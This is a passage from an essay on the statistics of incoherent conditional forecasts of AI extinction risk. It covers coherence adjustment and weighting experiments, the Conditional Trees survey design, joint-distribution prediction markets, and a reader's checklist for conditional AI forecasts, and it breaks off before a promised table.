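The algorithm treats the gap as an error, even though neither forecaster made a mistake. An analyst who has individual answers can avoid this problem by adjusting each person's forecasts separately and then pooling the whole distributions. Much of the published forecasting data on AI consists of group means or medians, so analysts can't use this method on it.

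### Experiments on adjustment

In *Scalable Algorithms for Aggregating Disparate Forecasts of Probability*, Predd, Kulkarni and colleagues tested adjustment on five panels of 17 to 47 people. Business students forecast share prices, other students forecast economic indicators, basketball fans forecast events in two Houston Rockets games, and Houston homeowners answered questions about local property and pollution. Each person judged 34 randomly chosen events. Ten were simple, 24 were combinations such as "A and B" or "A or not B", and none was conditional.

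The researchers adjusted answers both separately for each person and jointly for a whole panel. Their algorithm takes a small group of related events, such as A, B, and "A and B", finds the nearest coherent answers for that group, and carries the results over to the next. After several rounds the numbers stop changing. Searching every possible future would have been far too slow, since one panel's questions involved 30 simple events. The algorithm took about ten seconds on the largest panel, while an older method needed hours. It is faster because it enforces coherence only within the small groups, so the full set of answers may still contain contradictions.

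The table gives the average Brier penalty per forecast, where lower is better:

| Panel | People | Unadjusted | Each person adjusted | Plain average | Whole panel adjusted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share prices | 47 | 0.309 | 0.273 | 0.286 | 0.245 |
| Economic indicators | 31 | 0.243 | 0.220 | 0.207 | 0.200 |
| Basketball, first game | 29 | 0.239 | 0.205 | 0.203 | 0.188 |
| Basketball, second game | 36 | 0.228 | 0.207 | 0.196 | 0.191 |
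| Houston homeowners | 17 | 0.318 | 0.257 | 0.234 | 0.220 |

Adjusting each person's answers to make them coherent lowered the penalty by 9% to 19%. Plain averaging, with no adjustment for coherence, lowered it more in four of the five panels. Adjusting the whole panel's answers jointly lowered it the most in all five, but its advantage over the plain average was only 3% to 14%. In the four panels where averaging beat individual adjustment, it achieved 71% to 86% of the improvement from joint adjustment.

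The scoring theorem guarantees some of these gains, so a lower penalty alone does not show that adjustment uncovered anything the forecasters knew. The share-price and homeowner panels also started with penalties above 0.25, the penalty for answering 50% to every question, so almost any method that moved their extreme answers toward 50% would have helped them.

Predd and colleagues also used a measure that the theorem does not guarantee will improve. They took the average forecast for events that happened and subtracted the average for events that did not. Adjusting each person's answers raised this difference in every panel, for example from 0.064 to 0.109 for share prices and from 0.129 to 0.210 for the homeowners. The adjusted forecasts therefore better separated events that happened from those that didn't, which is the best evidence in these data that coherence brings out useful information.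 In four of the five panels, adjusting the whole panel did slightly worse on this measure than adjusting individuals.

This is probably because a person's answer to "A and B" also contains information about A. With 24 combined events per person, each simple event gets several indirect estimates, and adjustment combines them much as averaging would. A typical AI survey has only three or four numbers related by one equation, so there is much less to combine.

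Later work extended the basic method. *Aggregating forecasts of chance from incoherent and abstaining experts* (2008) explains that experts can skip questions they don't feel able to answer, and that plain averaging doesn't handle these gaps well. *Improving Aggregated Forecasts of Probability* (2011) used nearly half a million probability estimates from about 16,000 people for events related to the 2008 US presidential election. Accuracy improved when the researchers held some constraints fixed during the adjustment and when they corrected for a psychological bias in people's estimates, both of which add information that the law of total probability can't provide.

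Making professional analysts' answers coherent afterwards also improved their accuracy in *Boosting intelligence analysts' judgment accuracy* (Mandel, Karvetski and Dhami, 2018). The study compared analysts recently trained in a standard technique for weighing rival hypotheses with analysts from the same cohort who had no such training. Those who used the technique were less coherent and slightly less accurate than the others. The task was to judge rival explanations of given evidence, not to forecast events many years away.

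### Giving coherent people more weight

Adjustment changes what people said, while weighting changes how much each person counts. Researchers often use both, which makes it easy to credit one with the other's gains. Wang, Kulkarni and Poor (2009), in *Aggregating disparate judgments using a coherence penalty*, proposed that more coherent judges should get larger weights. One common formula is:

weight = e^(−β × d)

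Here d is the distance between a person's stated answers and their adjusted ones, and β sets how severe the penalty is. If β is zero, everyone gets equal weight. In the running example, d is 0.019. With β at 10, the forecaster gets 83% of the weight of a perfectly coherent person, even though their stated risk of extinction is less than half the implied risk. With β at 100, they get 15% of that weight.

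The largest test uses data from the 2008 election. *Aggregating Large Sets of Probabilistic Forecasts by Weighted Coherent Adjustment* (2011) reports that adjusted forecasts were significantly more accurate when people were weighted by their likely credibility than when they were weighted equally. Both methods adjusted the forecasts, so the difference measures the benefit of weighting, not of coherence.

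*Probabilistic Coherence Weighting for Optimizing Expert Forecasts* (2013) tested the idea on general knowledge. In two experiments, 58 psychology students judged four related statements on each of 60 topics. For example, they gave the probability that Neil Armstrong was the first man on the Moon, that he wasn't, that Buzz Aldrin was, and that either Armstrong or Aldrin was. Thirty students saw the related statements far apart, and 28 saw them one after another.

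In *The Wisdom of the Coherent*, Collins, Mandel and colleagues reanalysed those answers by drawing simulated groups of up to 100 students. They adjusted every student's answers before comparing weighted with equal-weighted averages, so any gain came from weighting alone. The best version reduced the average absolute error by 21.4%.

That figure makes weighting look better than it is, because averaging cannot reduce the absolute error on questions like these. Suppose two people give a true statement 90% and 50%. Their absolute errors are 10 and 50 points, and their average forecast of 70% is off by 30 points, the mean of the two. Under the Brier rule, averaging lowers the mean penalty from 0.13 to 0.09. Absolute error therefore leaves out the benefit that plain averaging had in the panels above. The simulated groups of 100 also contained many copies of the same 30 or so students, so the apparent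 reliability of the gains is weak evidence of how a new group would do.

Weighting the students' answers by coherence worked better when they had seen related statements far apart. With the statements side by side, anyone who noticed the connection could make the numbers add up. With dozens of other questions in between, students who knew the answer would still be consistent but those who were guessing often wouldn't, so coherence was a sign of knowledge.

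A student's coherence on one topic, such as the Moon landing, was a sign of how much they knew about that topic but a poor guide to their knowledge of others. When Collins and colleagues weighted students by their coherence on the other 59 topics, accuracy improved slightly among those who had seen the statements far apart and hardly at all among the rest. The poker study discussed earlier found a broader link, but all its questions concerned similar probabilities.

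Collins and colleagues also analysed 2,858 people's answers to a puzzle about an island with two species of turtle, which carry certain genes in different proportions. Participants received some of the probabilities and estimated others, including conditional ones. Weighting cut the average absolute error by up to 38%. The researchers knew of no earlier attempt to adjust conditional probabilities of this sort in this way, so this is the closest of these experiments to the AI case.

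It is similar only in form. The experimenters had supplied correct values for several of the probabilities, and Bayes' theorem determined the rest, so anyone who used those values and reasoned coherently got the right answer. In an AI forecast, nobody supplies the correct P(C), and reasoning coherently from a wrong one gives a wrong P(U).

Even on the turtle island, some people gave coherent answers that were badly wrong. Four of them answered 50% to every question, which satisfied the equations. Under the weighting that penalized incoherence most, they could dominate a group's combined answer. Groups of 100 sometimes did worse than groups of 25 because they were more likely to include one of the four.

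Something similar would happen with Good Judgment's reviews of Carlsmith's argument. The reviewer who put the total risk at about one in 11 million would keep full weight, since that matches the product of their probabilities for the six premises. The reviewer who put the total at 15%, but whose premise probabilities multiply to 0.4%, would lose about three quarters of their weight with β at 10. If that reviewer misread the column heading, which seems quite possible, the group forecast would fall because of the spreadsheet's wording.

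### Using the reasoning behind each forecast

Adjustment might work better if we could tell which number was wrong. Kate Yuan, Rohan Alur and their co-authors pursue this idea for language models in *Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts*. In their example, a forecaster gives a candidate a 40% chance of winning by at least 1% of the vote and a 50% chance of winning by at least 5%. The nearest coherent answer is 45% for both. If the right probabilities are 50% and 40%, both forecasts improve. If they are 40% and 30%, the first forecast was already right and the adjustment makes it worse, even though the total squared error falls from 0.04 to 0.025.

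Yuan and colleagues started with forecasts from OpenAI's GPT-5.1, which could search the web for news from before each question's release. For each question, another model wrote related questions about the opposite event, a set of alternatives of which exactly one must happen, and a series of increasingly broad events. GPT-5.1 forecast each of these separately and recorded its reasons. The researchers then trained a smaller open model to read all the forecasts and reasons for each group of related questions and revise the forecasts. The training rewarded accuracy, consistency and closeness to the original forecasts about equally.

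The test used 1,587 questions released between May and July 2026, from prediction markets and from sources such as economic databases. The table shows how each method changed the Brier penalty on the original questions, relative to GPT-5.1's single forecasts:

| Method | Change in Brier penalty |
|---|---|
| Trained model, full method | −9.3% |
| Trained model, no reward for consistency | −9.7% |
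| Trained model, ten runs of the same question instead of related questions | −8.9% |
| Average of ten GPT-5.1 forecasts | −6.6% |
| Nearest coherent set | −2.8% |
| Trained model, without the written reasons | −2.7% |
| GPT-5.1 told to make its forecasts consistent | +4.0% |

Replacing the forecasts with the nearest coherent set removed every contradiction but improved accuracy less than half as much as averaging ten forecasts did. Telling GPT-5.1 to reconcile its numbers also removed every contradiction but made the forecasts worse. These results match the earlier test of ArbitrageForecaster, in which more consistent forecasts were not reliably more accurate.

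The full method's forecasts are far more consistent than the original ones. The typical gap between 100% and the combined probability of an event and its opposite fell from about 22 percentage points to about 7. But the gain in accuracy doesn't seem to come from consistency. The model was just as accurate without the reward for consistency, and nearly as accurate when it saw no related questions. The small differences among the top three rows could be due to chance, and so could the full method's lead over the average of ten forecasts. Removing the written reasons, however, eliminated most of the gain.

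The experiment is therefore good evidence that forecasts can become consistent without losing accuracy, but weaker evidence that resolving contradictions is what makes them accurate. It also included no conditional forecasts. The method handles opposites, sets of alternatives and nested events, and Yuan and colleagues leave other relationships to future work.

Forecasters' reasons could still help correct AI forecasts. Suppose a forecaster discusses only misuse by terrorists when explaining a 2% risk of extinction, but discusses AI systems escaping human control when explaining a 10% risk given AGI. An analyst could reasonably conclude that P(U) omitted this second risk, and raise P(U) to 4.4% instead of adjusting all four numbers. The trained model learned to make such judgments from questions that had resolved, but an analyst working on extinction would have no comparable record to learn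 from.

### Would the gains carry over to AI risk?

Every gain described here comes from questions with known answers, such as election results, basketball games and facts about the Moon landing. The questions about extinction by 2100 have not resolved, so nobody can check whether the adjusted forecasts are more accurate than the originals. Whether to expect similar gains on them depends on how similar the two kinds of question are, and they differ in ways that matter for both remedies.

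Least squares works especially poorly with very low probabilities. Suppose a forecaster gives AGI by 2070 a 30% chance, and extinction a 1% chance if AGI arrives, 0.1% if it doesn't, and 0.1% overall. The first three forecasts imply an overall extinction risk of 0.37%. Least squares with equal trust in all four forecasts raises the overall risk, P(U), to 0.28%, nearly three times the stated figure, and lowers the risk without AGI, P(U|not C), to zero. The algorithm treats these changes as tiny because no forecast moves by more than a fifth of a percentage point. Using log-odds avoids the zero but brings back the sensitivity to rounding described earlier.

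Coherence weighting worked for the Moon landing because some students knew the answer and the method gave them more weight. Nobody knows whether AI will cause extinction, so there may be no such people to find. A forecaster can be coherent by thinking carefully about every answer, by multiplying the probabilities on a calculator, or by firmly believing that AGI makes no difference, and would get the same weight in each case.

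Neither remedy helps when forecasts are coherent but wrong. Adjusting the forecasts for coherence would not remove the disagreement between the experts' 16.8% and the superforecasters' 0.25%.

AI questions that resolve within a year would allow a fairer test. Researchers could ask for all four probabilities on, say, several hundred questions about benchmarks, company revenue and regulation, then compare adjusted forecasts, weighted averages and plain averages once the answers are in. The study would have to be large because only one of each pair of conditional forecasts could be scored, depending on whether the condition happened. The same limit will apply in 2030 to the scenario forecasts collected by Karger and colleagues. At most one of each economist's three conditional growth forecasts can be scored, and all the economists will be scored against the same figure for US growth.

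## Whether better questions prevent incoherence

An analyst who corrects published forecasts has to guess which number the forecaster would have changed. Survey designers can avoid that guess by pointing out a contradiction while the forecaster can still resolve it, or by asking only questions whose answers can't conflict. The most thorough attempt at this for AI risk is *Conditional Trees*, the Forecasting Research Institute's 2024 study of experts and superforecasters. McCaslin and colleagues warn in the study that there is little experimental evidence on how best to ask for conditional forecasts, or on whether people make them accurately.

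### A survey with a coherence check

The researchers interviewed 21 experts and three superforecasters about which events would most change their forecasts of extinction from AI by 2100. They turned the interviews into 75 forecasting questions, and eight superforecasters made snap forecasts, spending about a minute on each question. The main survey used 11 of the 75 questions plus two popular ones from Metaculus, and the same eight superforecasters spent about 20 minutes on each. The 11 experts each answered three or six randomly chosen questions, so only four to six of them forecast any one event.

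Respondents first gave P(U), then P(C) and P(U|C) for each event. The survey software checked whether P(U) was greater than P(C)P(U|C) and, if it wasn't, prompted the respondent to revise, but only once per question. If the new answers also failed the check, the researchers contacted the respondent afterwards to request a correction.

McCaslin and colleagues don't report how often the coherence prompt appeared, only that forecasters "often initially struggled" to give coherent conditional forecasts. The study's only count comes from the interviews, where one expert gave incoherent probabilities for three events. The interviewers did not routinely ask for P(C), which they later regretted, so they could have spotted few contradictions between conditional and unconditional forecasts. The snap forecasts may be better evidence, because the study describes no coherence prompt in that round and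 the answers are public.

This test checks only the one-sided bound, and it is slightly too strict. Someone who thinks AI can cause extinction only if C happens would coherently set P(U) equal to P(C)P(U|C), but would fail the test.

### Passing the check without resolving the contradiction

The survey never asked for P(U|not C), and that matters because of how the researchers measured whether an event was informative. Their measure is the average amount by which learning the answer to C would change a person's forecast of U:

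value of information = P(C) × D(P(U|C), P(U)) + P(not C) × D(P(U|not C), P(U))

D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability is from another: D(p, q) = p ln(p/q) + (1 − p) ln((1 − p)/(1 − q)). Dividing the result by the value of learning U itself gives the share of the person's uncertainty that C would resolve. The formula uses P(U|not C), which has to be calculated from the survey's three answers with the law of total probability. If the answers break the bound, P(U|not C) is negative and the formula is undefined.

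Suppose the invented forecaster from earlier took this survey, with 30% for AGI, 10% for extinction given AGI and 2% for extinction overall. The prompt would appear, since 2% is less than 3%. The forecaster could satisfy it in several ways:

| Repair | P(C) | P(U\|C) | P(U) | Implied P(U\|not C) | Share of uncertainty resolved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raise P(U) to 4.4% | 30% | 10% | 4.4% | 2% | 8% |
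| Raise P(U) just enough to pass | 30% | 10% | 3.1% | 0.14% | 24% |
| Lower P(U\|C) just enough to pass | 30% | 6.5% | 2% | 0.07% | 22% |
| Lower P(C) just enough to pass | 19% | 10% | 2% | 0.12% | 29% |

Only the first repair agrees with the 2% this person would have given for extinction without AGI. The other three imply almost no risk unless AGI arrives by 2070, which makes AGI look about three times as informative as it should. For comparison, the event that the superforecasters found most informative on average resolved 6.3% of their uncertainty. There is no sign that respondents made minimal repairs like these, but a prompt that tests only the bound gives them no reason to revise their forecasts beyond satisfying it.

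According to a note in the study, respondents could not later revise an opening forecast, but it is unclear whether this was their own P(U) or their guess at what the experts would say. If it was P(U), anyone who saw the prompt could satisfy it only by lowering P(C) or P(U|C), even if their mistake was in P(U).

### Forecasting all sixteen combinations

A later exercise also covered futures in which the conditions fail. McCaslin and colleagues chose four events: administrative disempowerment by 2030, expert agreement by 2030 that extinction-level pathogens are feasible, an AI accident by 2050 that kills over a million people and is followed by an ineffectual response, and the shutdown of a power-seeking AI by 2050. Each event could happen or not, which made 16 possible combinations. Seven of the eight superforecasters estimated the probability of each combination and the risk of extinction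 within it.

The 16 probabilities had to add up to 100%. A spreadsheet multiplied each by the corresponding risk and showed the forecaster the total, which was the P(U) their answers implied.

These answers determine P(C), P(U|C) and P(U|not C) for all four events, so numbers calculated from them are always consistent with one another. But each person has 31 numbers to choose freely, and with ten events there would be 2,047. The researchers considered the task too laborious to give to the experts.

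The group's combined P(U) was 0.94%, compared with 0.25% in the main survey. If all four events happened, the risk would be 10.7 times that, and if none did, 0.3 times. This format also removes some of the odd results of averaging. In a supplementary survey after the main one, the superforecasters' mean relative risk for the AI accident was 23.2. In the combined forecast, no single event can have a relative risk above 10.7, because the risk given that event is a weighted average of the risks in the combinations that include it. An impossible product such as the earlier 16% × 13.4 can't occur either.

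Most of the rise from 0.25% to 0.94% comes from one superforecaster, who went from 1% to 4.2%. Another went from 0.1% to 0.4%, and the other five didn't change their P(U). The two increases total 3.5 percentage points, which raises the average of seven people by 0.5 points. The original eight forecasts added up to about 2 points, so the seven people's new forecasts can average at most about 5.5 / 7, or 0.8%. The gap between 0.8% and 0.94% probably comes from the separate averaging described earlier, though it could also mean that some people's combinations implied more risk than the P(U) they stated.

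The five unchanged forecasts are weak evidence that those people had been coherent, because each person's spreadsheet displayed their earlier P(U) and conditional forecasts. Someone who saw an implied total of 0.3% next to an earlier answer of 0.1% could have lowered a few risk estimates until the two matched.

### Did the exercise change anyone's mind?

Both changes were roughly fourfold increases. Increases would be expected if people think of few possibilities when asked only about extinction, and more when given a list of scenarios. But the main survey took place in July 2023 and the exercise between February and May 2024, and McCaslin and colleagues note that events in between could also explain the changes.

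The format could also push estimates too high, because people may spread probability too evenly over a long list and give an unlikely combination 2% when they would otherwise have said 0.5%. In the group's combined forecast, the risk is about 10% if all four events happen and 0.3% if none does. Moving one percentage point of probability from the second case to the first therefore raises P(U) by almost 0.1 percentage points, a large change for people who began at 0.25% on average.

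An appendix to the study shows how much individuals' other answers could vary. It compares the superforecasters' snap forecasts with their more considered ones, most of which they gave in the main survey two months later. The table gives the correlations between the two rounds:

| Answer | Events by 2030 | Events by 2050 or 2070 |
|---|---|---|
| P(C) | 0.37 | 0.50 |
| P(U\|C) | 0.20 | 0.92 |
| Share of uncertainty resolved | 0.03 | 0.99 |

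The two very high correlations are probably largely due to one person, who gave extreme answers about the AI accident both times. For most of the other later events, the correlation between the two rounds' shares was only 0.1 to 0.4. One superforecaster's first-round answers implied that administrative disempowerment would resolve 1.8% of their uncertainty, and their second-round answers to the same question implied 25%. In the snap round, everyone's answers implied that revenue from deep learning was completely uninformative, although it ranked second among the events for 2030 in the main survey.

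Answers should differ somewhat between one minute of thought and 20, and the researchers had reworded a few questions in between. Even so, these correlations suggest that a coherence prompt makes answers given on one day consistent with each other, though answers given on another day might be just as consistent and have quite different values. The appendix doesn't compare P(U) between rounds, so it doesn't establish whether a fourfold change is unusual.

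Other evidence suggests that this group's forecasts of catastrophe were fairly stable. In spring 2023 all eight superforecasters had taken part in *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, an earlier project in which the Forecasting Research Institute paired people sceptical of AI risk with people worried about it. The sceptics spent a median of 80 hours on it over eight weeks, and their median probability of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 rose from 0.10% to 0.12%. This suggests, but only weakly, that the scenario exercise changed forecasts more than argument did, because two people out of seven can quadruple their forecasts without moving the median.

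An inexpensive randomised trial could settle this. Half of a panel would forecast the 16 combinations, and the other half would spend the same time reconsidering P(U) directly. Any difference between the halves would be due to the format, since both would have seen the same news.

### Asking for the parts in place of the whole

In a simpler design, the forecaster gives only P(C), P(U|C) and P(U|not C), and the researcher calculates P(U) from them. *Conditioned assessment of subjective probabilities* (1996) tested this in two experiments in which graduate business students answered 32 general knowledge questions, both directly and through a related event. The calculated answers were more accurate than the direct ones under a quadratic scoring rule, and they changed less when students took the questionnaire again. The paper attributes the improvement to combining several numbers, which partly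 cancels random errors and makes the results less extreme.

How much error cancels depends on the parts. Ravinder, Kleinmuntz and Dyer (1988), in *The Reliability of Subjective Probabilities Obtained Through Decomposition*, derived an expression for the random error of a calculated answer from the properties of its components. If the errors in the three parts are independent and fairly small, the variance of the calculated P(U) is approximately:

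P(C)² × var(P(U|C)) + P(not C)² × var(P(U|not C)) + (P(U|C) − P(U|not C))² × var(P(C))

Splitting a general knowledge question into its three parts can reduce error. If the parts are 50%, 60% and 40%, and every judgment, including a direct answer to the whole question, is typically off by 10 percentage points, the calculated answer is typically off by about 7.

In the AI example of 30%, 10% and 2%, calculating P(U) from the other probabilities may not be more accurate than asking for it directly. If people judged P(C) to within 10 points, P(U|C) to within 5, and P(U|not C) and P(U) to within 1, the calculated P(U) would have a typical error of nearly 2 points, twice that of the direct answer. Most of that error would come from P(U|C), which requires the forecaster to imagine an unfamiliar world. These error sizes are invented, but they show why a result from general knowledge questions may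 not carry over. Making answers less extreme helps when people are overconfident about trivia, but it could make them less accurate when the correct answer is a fraction of 1%.

A small change in the condition can also reverse its effect. The experts in *Conditional Trees* thought that administrative disempowerment by AI would make extinction more likely. A reader suggested that such a warning might instead lead governments to act and reduce the risk. The Forecasting Research Institute replied that the worried participants in *Roots of Disagreement*, many of whom also took part in *Conditional Trees*, had lowered their estimates when the condition was a series of AI disasters that killed many people or did great damage. It suggested that people may expect a weaker response to disempowerment than to deaths, or that the samples were too small to be reliable. If a survey calculates P(U) from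 one such condition, the result depends on how well respondents understand that condition.

### Reconciling the numbers with the forecaster

Researchers can also ask for both the overall forecast and its components, and treat any conflict between them as information. Lindley, Tversky and Brown (1978), in *On the Reconciliation of Probability Assessments*, compare the forecaster to a surveyor whose measured angles and distances don't quite fit together. The surveyor keeps the extra measurements because combining them gives a better map than any one of them would.

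In their example, a forecaster puts the chance of a major US energy crisis within ten years at 70%. Asked about solar power, the same person says 50% if effective new methods of using it appear and 80% if they don't, and thinks the two cases equally likely. The implied forecast is 65%. Suppose that the 50% chance of new solar methods is correct and that the errors in the other three answers are independent and of equal size. The implied forecast averages two judgments, so its error variance is half that of the direct answer, and it gets twice the weight:

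(70% + 2 × 65%) / 3 = 67%

The reconciled figure has a third of the direct answer's error variance. Lindley and colleagues caution that the gain is much smaller when the errors tend to go in the same direction, which they expect in most applications. For example, a forecaster who is too gloomy about oil supplies will probably be too gloomy in all three answers.

Lindley and colleagues used the least-squares adjustment described earlier, but let the forecaster help choose the weights. One subject gave probabilities for five possible causes of their own death, which added up to only 83%. With equal weights, the adjustment would add 3.4 points to each. The researchers also asked the subject for a range around each answer, and made larger corrections to answers with wider ranges.

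The same extra question would change the result for the invented AI forecaster. Trusting all four numbers equally gave a P(U) of 3.5%. If the forecaster said that P(U) and P(U|not C) could each be off by about one percentage point but P(U|C) by about five, and P(C) stayed at 30%, the direct answer of 2% would get almost three times the weight of the implied 4.4%. The reconciled P(U) would then be 2.6%.

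These calculations estimate what the forecaster believes. Someone relying on the forecast wants to know what will happen, and Lindley and colleagues treat that as a separate calculation. In their example, a person gives an event a 60% probability and its opposite 30%. Reconciling these gives 65% for the event. An investigator who thinks this person tends to give high probabilities to events that happen and low ones to events that don't might reasonably conclude that the chance is 77%. There is no track record for forecasts of extinction, so a reader of AI forecasts can seldom make this second calculation with any confidence.

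### Markets that keep one joint distribution

SciCast, a science and technology prediction market that George Mason University ran in the mid-2010s, prevented contradictions by calculating the prices of linked questions from a single probability distribution. When someone traded on one question, an automatic market maker updated the distribution and all the prices that depended on it, so the market didn't rely on traders to notice conflicts.

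The table shows how such a market would handle the AI example, starting from coherent prices:

| | P(C) | P(U\|C) | P(U\|not C) | P(U) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting prices | 30% | 10% | 2% | 4.4% |
| A trader raises P(U\|C) to 20% | 30% | 20% | 2% | 7.4% |
| A trader instead lowers P(U) to 2% | 29.0% | 4.7% | 0.9% | 2% |

When the trader raises P(U|C), the market maker moves probability between futures that include AGI. P(C) and P(U|not C) stay the same, and P(U) rises by the amount the law of total probability requires. When the trader lowers P(U), the market maker lowers the probability of every future with extinction by the same factor and raises the probability of all the others. Extinction is more likely in futures with AGI, so P(C) also falls slightly, and P(U|C) falls by more than half.

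The trader may not have wanted either change. Perhaps they think extinction given AGI really is 10% likely and that AGI itself is unlikely. They can express this view through further trades, but if they stop after the first one, the displayed prices will imply a value for P(U|C) that nobody expressed.

A distribution over every combination of answers soon becomes too large to store as questions are added, so SciCast used a network that recorded only selected links between questions. Two questions are independent in this network if no path connects them. If no path links the questions about AGI and extinction, the market's estimate of extinction risk is the same with AGI as without it. These estimates are coherent but probably wrong. A joint distribution also doesn't make it more attractive to trade on outcomes that settle in 2100.

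### Does forced coherence hide uncertainty?

Each of these designs can yield coherent published numbers from someone whose beliefs are incoherent. Brown and Lindley (1978), in *Reconciling Incoherent Judgments (RIJ)*, raised this problem about decision analysis in general. An analyst who asks for only as many numbers as a model needs will never find a contradiction, however confused the person is. They describe a US defence official who had to estimate how many soldiers the Soviet Union had in Eastern Europe. He could multiply the number of installations by the number of soldiers at each, update a figure from an earlier study, or scale up a reliable count for part of Poland. The methods gave quite different probability distributions and supported different defence decisions. If he had used only one method, he would have seemed much more certain than was justified.

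The objection applies most strongly to asking only for the parts, because without a separate overall forecast to compare them with, a conflict can't be detected. It applies less to the check in *Conditional Trees*, where the forecaster at least learned of the conflict and chose how to resolve it. But the published answers don't show who had to revise or by how much, so readers can't distinguish a superforecaster who said 0.25% from the start from one who wavered between 0.1% and 1% before settling on 0.25%.

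Asking for ranges would preserve more of this uncertainty. Suppose a forecaster gives a 20% to 40% chance of AGI by 2070, a 5% to 15% chance of extinction if it arrives by then, a 0.5% to 3% chance of extinction if it doesn't, and a 1% to 4% chance of extinction overall. The first three ranges imply an overall risk between 1.4% and 7.8%. This overlaps with the stated range, so the forecasts are coherent if the overall risk is between 1.4% and 4%. If the ranges didn't overlap, vagueness couldn't explain the conflict, and the researcher would have good reason to ask about it.

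The worry that a prompt will make forecasters change the better of their two numbers is harder to answer. Brown and Lindley suggest favouring the answers that would change least with more thought, but a more stable answer is not necessarily more accurate. If a forecaster had repeated "2%" for years and never considered P(U|C) before the survey, their P(U) would be more stable even if their P(U|C) reflected better thinking.

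Researchers could collect evidence on this by saving forecasters' answers from before and after each prompt, along with their reasons for any changes. They could then count the contradictions and, on questions that resolve, check whether the revisions improved the forecasts. The Forecasting Research Institute has already tried conditional trees on baseball games, where results come soon enough to score both sets of answers.

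## How to read a conditional AI forecast

Researchers can ask a forecaster about a contradiction, but most readers see only the published figures, often in a claim such as "a licensing law would cut the risk of an AI catastrophe by a third". Readers can usually judge how far to trust such a claim by doing a few calculations.

### Checking the numbers

Suppose the sentence comes from an invented report. Its forecaster gives a 2% chance of an AI catastrophe by 2050 if Congress passes a licensing law for advanced AI by 2030, and 3% if it doesn't. The first step is to look for the other two numbers, P(C) and P(U), perhaps in an appendix. If the report leaves some of the four out, the rest still restrict them:

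| Missing | What the other numbers imply |
|---|---|
| P(U) | P(C)P(U\|C) + P(not C)P(U\|not C) |
| P(C) | (P(U) − P(U\|not C)) / (P(U\|C) − P(U\|not C)) |
| P(U\|not C) | (P(U) − P(C)P(U\|C)) / P(not C) |
| P(C) and P(U) | P(U) lies between the two conditional forecasts |
| P(C) and P(U\|not C) | P(C) is at most P(U) / P(U\|C) |

If a calculated probability is below 0% or above 100%, the published numbers conflict.

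The second step is to check that the probabilities can be used together. *Conditional Regulation of Frontier AI with Automated Insider Forecasts* (Abaluck, 2026) lists five things that a conditional forecast of an AI disaster should specify: the condition, the outcome and how severe it must be, the deadline, the population covered, and the part AI must play. In Abaluck's example, the condition is that OpenAI releases a model called GPT-7 before June 2028 without extra safeguards. A forecast that assumes a release with safeguards can't serve as P(U|not C), because "not C" also includes a later release or no release at all.

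If the definitions and dates match, the reader can calculate the residual and check whether rounding could explain it. Finally, the reader can compare the residual with the difference between the two conditional forecasts, because the claim about the policy depends on that difference.

### When the residual is larger than the claimed effect

In the invented report's appendix, the law has a 40% chance of passing and the overall risk of catastrophe is 5%. The conditional forecasts, 2% if the law passes and 3% if it doesn't, imply an overall risk of 0.4 × 2% + 0.6 × 3% = 2.6%. The residual is 2.4 percentage points, more than twice the one-point reduction attributed to the law. Changing the law's chance of passing can't close the gap, because the implied risk would still be between 2% and 3%. Rounding can't either, because the 5% could be no lower than 4.5% before rounding, and the 3% no higher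 than 3.5%.

What the law appears to do depends on which number was wrong:

| Number at fault | Risk with the law | Risk without it | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| P(U), which should be 2.6% | 2% | 3% | 1 point lower with the law |
| Both conditional forecasts, by the same amount | 4.4% | 5.4% | 1 point lower |
| Both conditional forecasts, by the same factor | 3.8% | 5.8% | 1.9 points lower |
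| Only P(U\|not C) | 2% | 7% | 5 points lower |
| Only P(U\|C) | 8% | 3% | 5 points higher |

The law goes with a lower risk in four of the five rows, but the size of the reduction is unknown. The forecaster's reasons may narrow the possibilities. If the forecaster ignored AI systems built abroad, which an American law might hardly affect, both conditional forecasts were probably too low by a similar amount, and the one-point difference between them could still be about right. If the forecaster gave no reasons, the report is poor evidence for any particular figure. A one-point error in P(U|C) would be enough to eliminate the benefit, and the errors in these numbers must add up to at least 2.4 points.

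A residual may also mean that the forecaster changed their mind partway through. *Conditional Forecasting as Model Parameterization* (Molly, 2025) describes someone who first puts an outcome at 10%, then thinks about a related event and gives answers that imply 13%, which leaves the 10% out of date. Molly treats the discrepancy as useful information, since an event that changes a person's forecast when they consider it must matter to them. A reader can seldom tell whether this happened unless the report gives the order of the questions and the time spent on each.

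### What an "unconditional" forecast may assume

Sometimes P(U) doesn't fit because it is actually a conditional forecast. Someone who wants to warn about AI may give the risk assuming governments take no new action. *Predictions about catastrophic risks are often self-defeating* compares this to climate change, where dire forecasts have encouraged policies that make the worst outcomes less likely. The essay also suggests that part of the disagreement about AI risk comes from people silently assuming different responses by companies and governments.

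Suppose an expert says that the risk of catastrophe is 10%, but 2% if governments regulate AI strictly, which she thinks is 50% likely. If the 10% was her forecast for a world without strict regulation, her overall forecast is 6%. A reader who took the 10% as her unconditional forecast, P(U), would see a four-point inconsistency that doesn't exist.

A P(U) that equals one of the conditional forecasts may itself be conditional. The forecaster in the running example gave 2% both for extinction overall and for extinction if AGI doesn't arrive by 2070. They may have pictured a future in which AI continues much as it is now, and answered for that future both times. If so, the forecast for extinction without AGI can stay at 2%, and the overall forecast should rise to 4.4%. Phrases such as "on the current trajectory" are a more reliable sign that a forecast is conditional. Abaluck makes the condition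 explicit by asking for the risk if a company's current and planned research continues.

A forecast can also account for how people will respond to it, as a reader of the essay pointed out in a comment. Suppose the risk would be 12% if nobody published a forecast, and each percentage point in a published forecast prompts precautions that reduce the risk by half a point. Publishing 12% would lower the risk to 6%, making the forecast wrong, whereas publishing 8% would lower it to 8%. Forecasters who say 12% and 8% may therefore agree about the risk, with the first estimating it without a published forecast and the second estimating it after their own forecast is published.

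### Why the difference is not the effect of a policy

A policymaker can still be misled by coherent forecasts with well-matched definitions. In *Introducing Decision Forecasts*, FutureSearch, a company that sells AI-generated forecasts, describes asking the model Claude Opus 5 about a pause on training the most advanced AI systems. The model gave a 62% chance of an AI-caused event with more than $1 billion in damages if Congress legislated a pause before the end of 2026, and 8% if it didn't. It gave the pause a 1.5% chance. These answers are coherent and imply an overall risk of about 8.8%.

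They seem to show that a pause would make disaster nearly eight times as likely. The model's explanation was different: Congress was so unlikely to pass such a law that, if it did, some shock had probably forced it to. The shock would account for both the law and the damage. The invented figures below, for 10,000 possible futures, reproduce all three of the model's answers even though a pause lowers the risk whether or not there is a shock:

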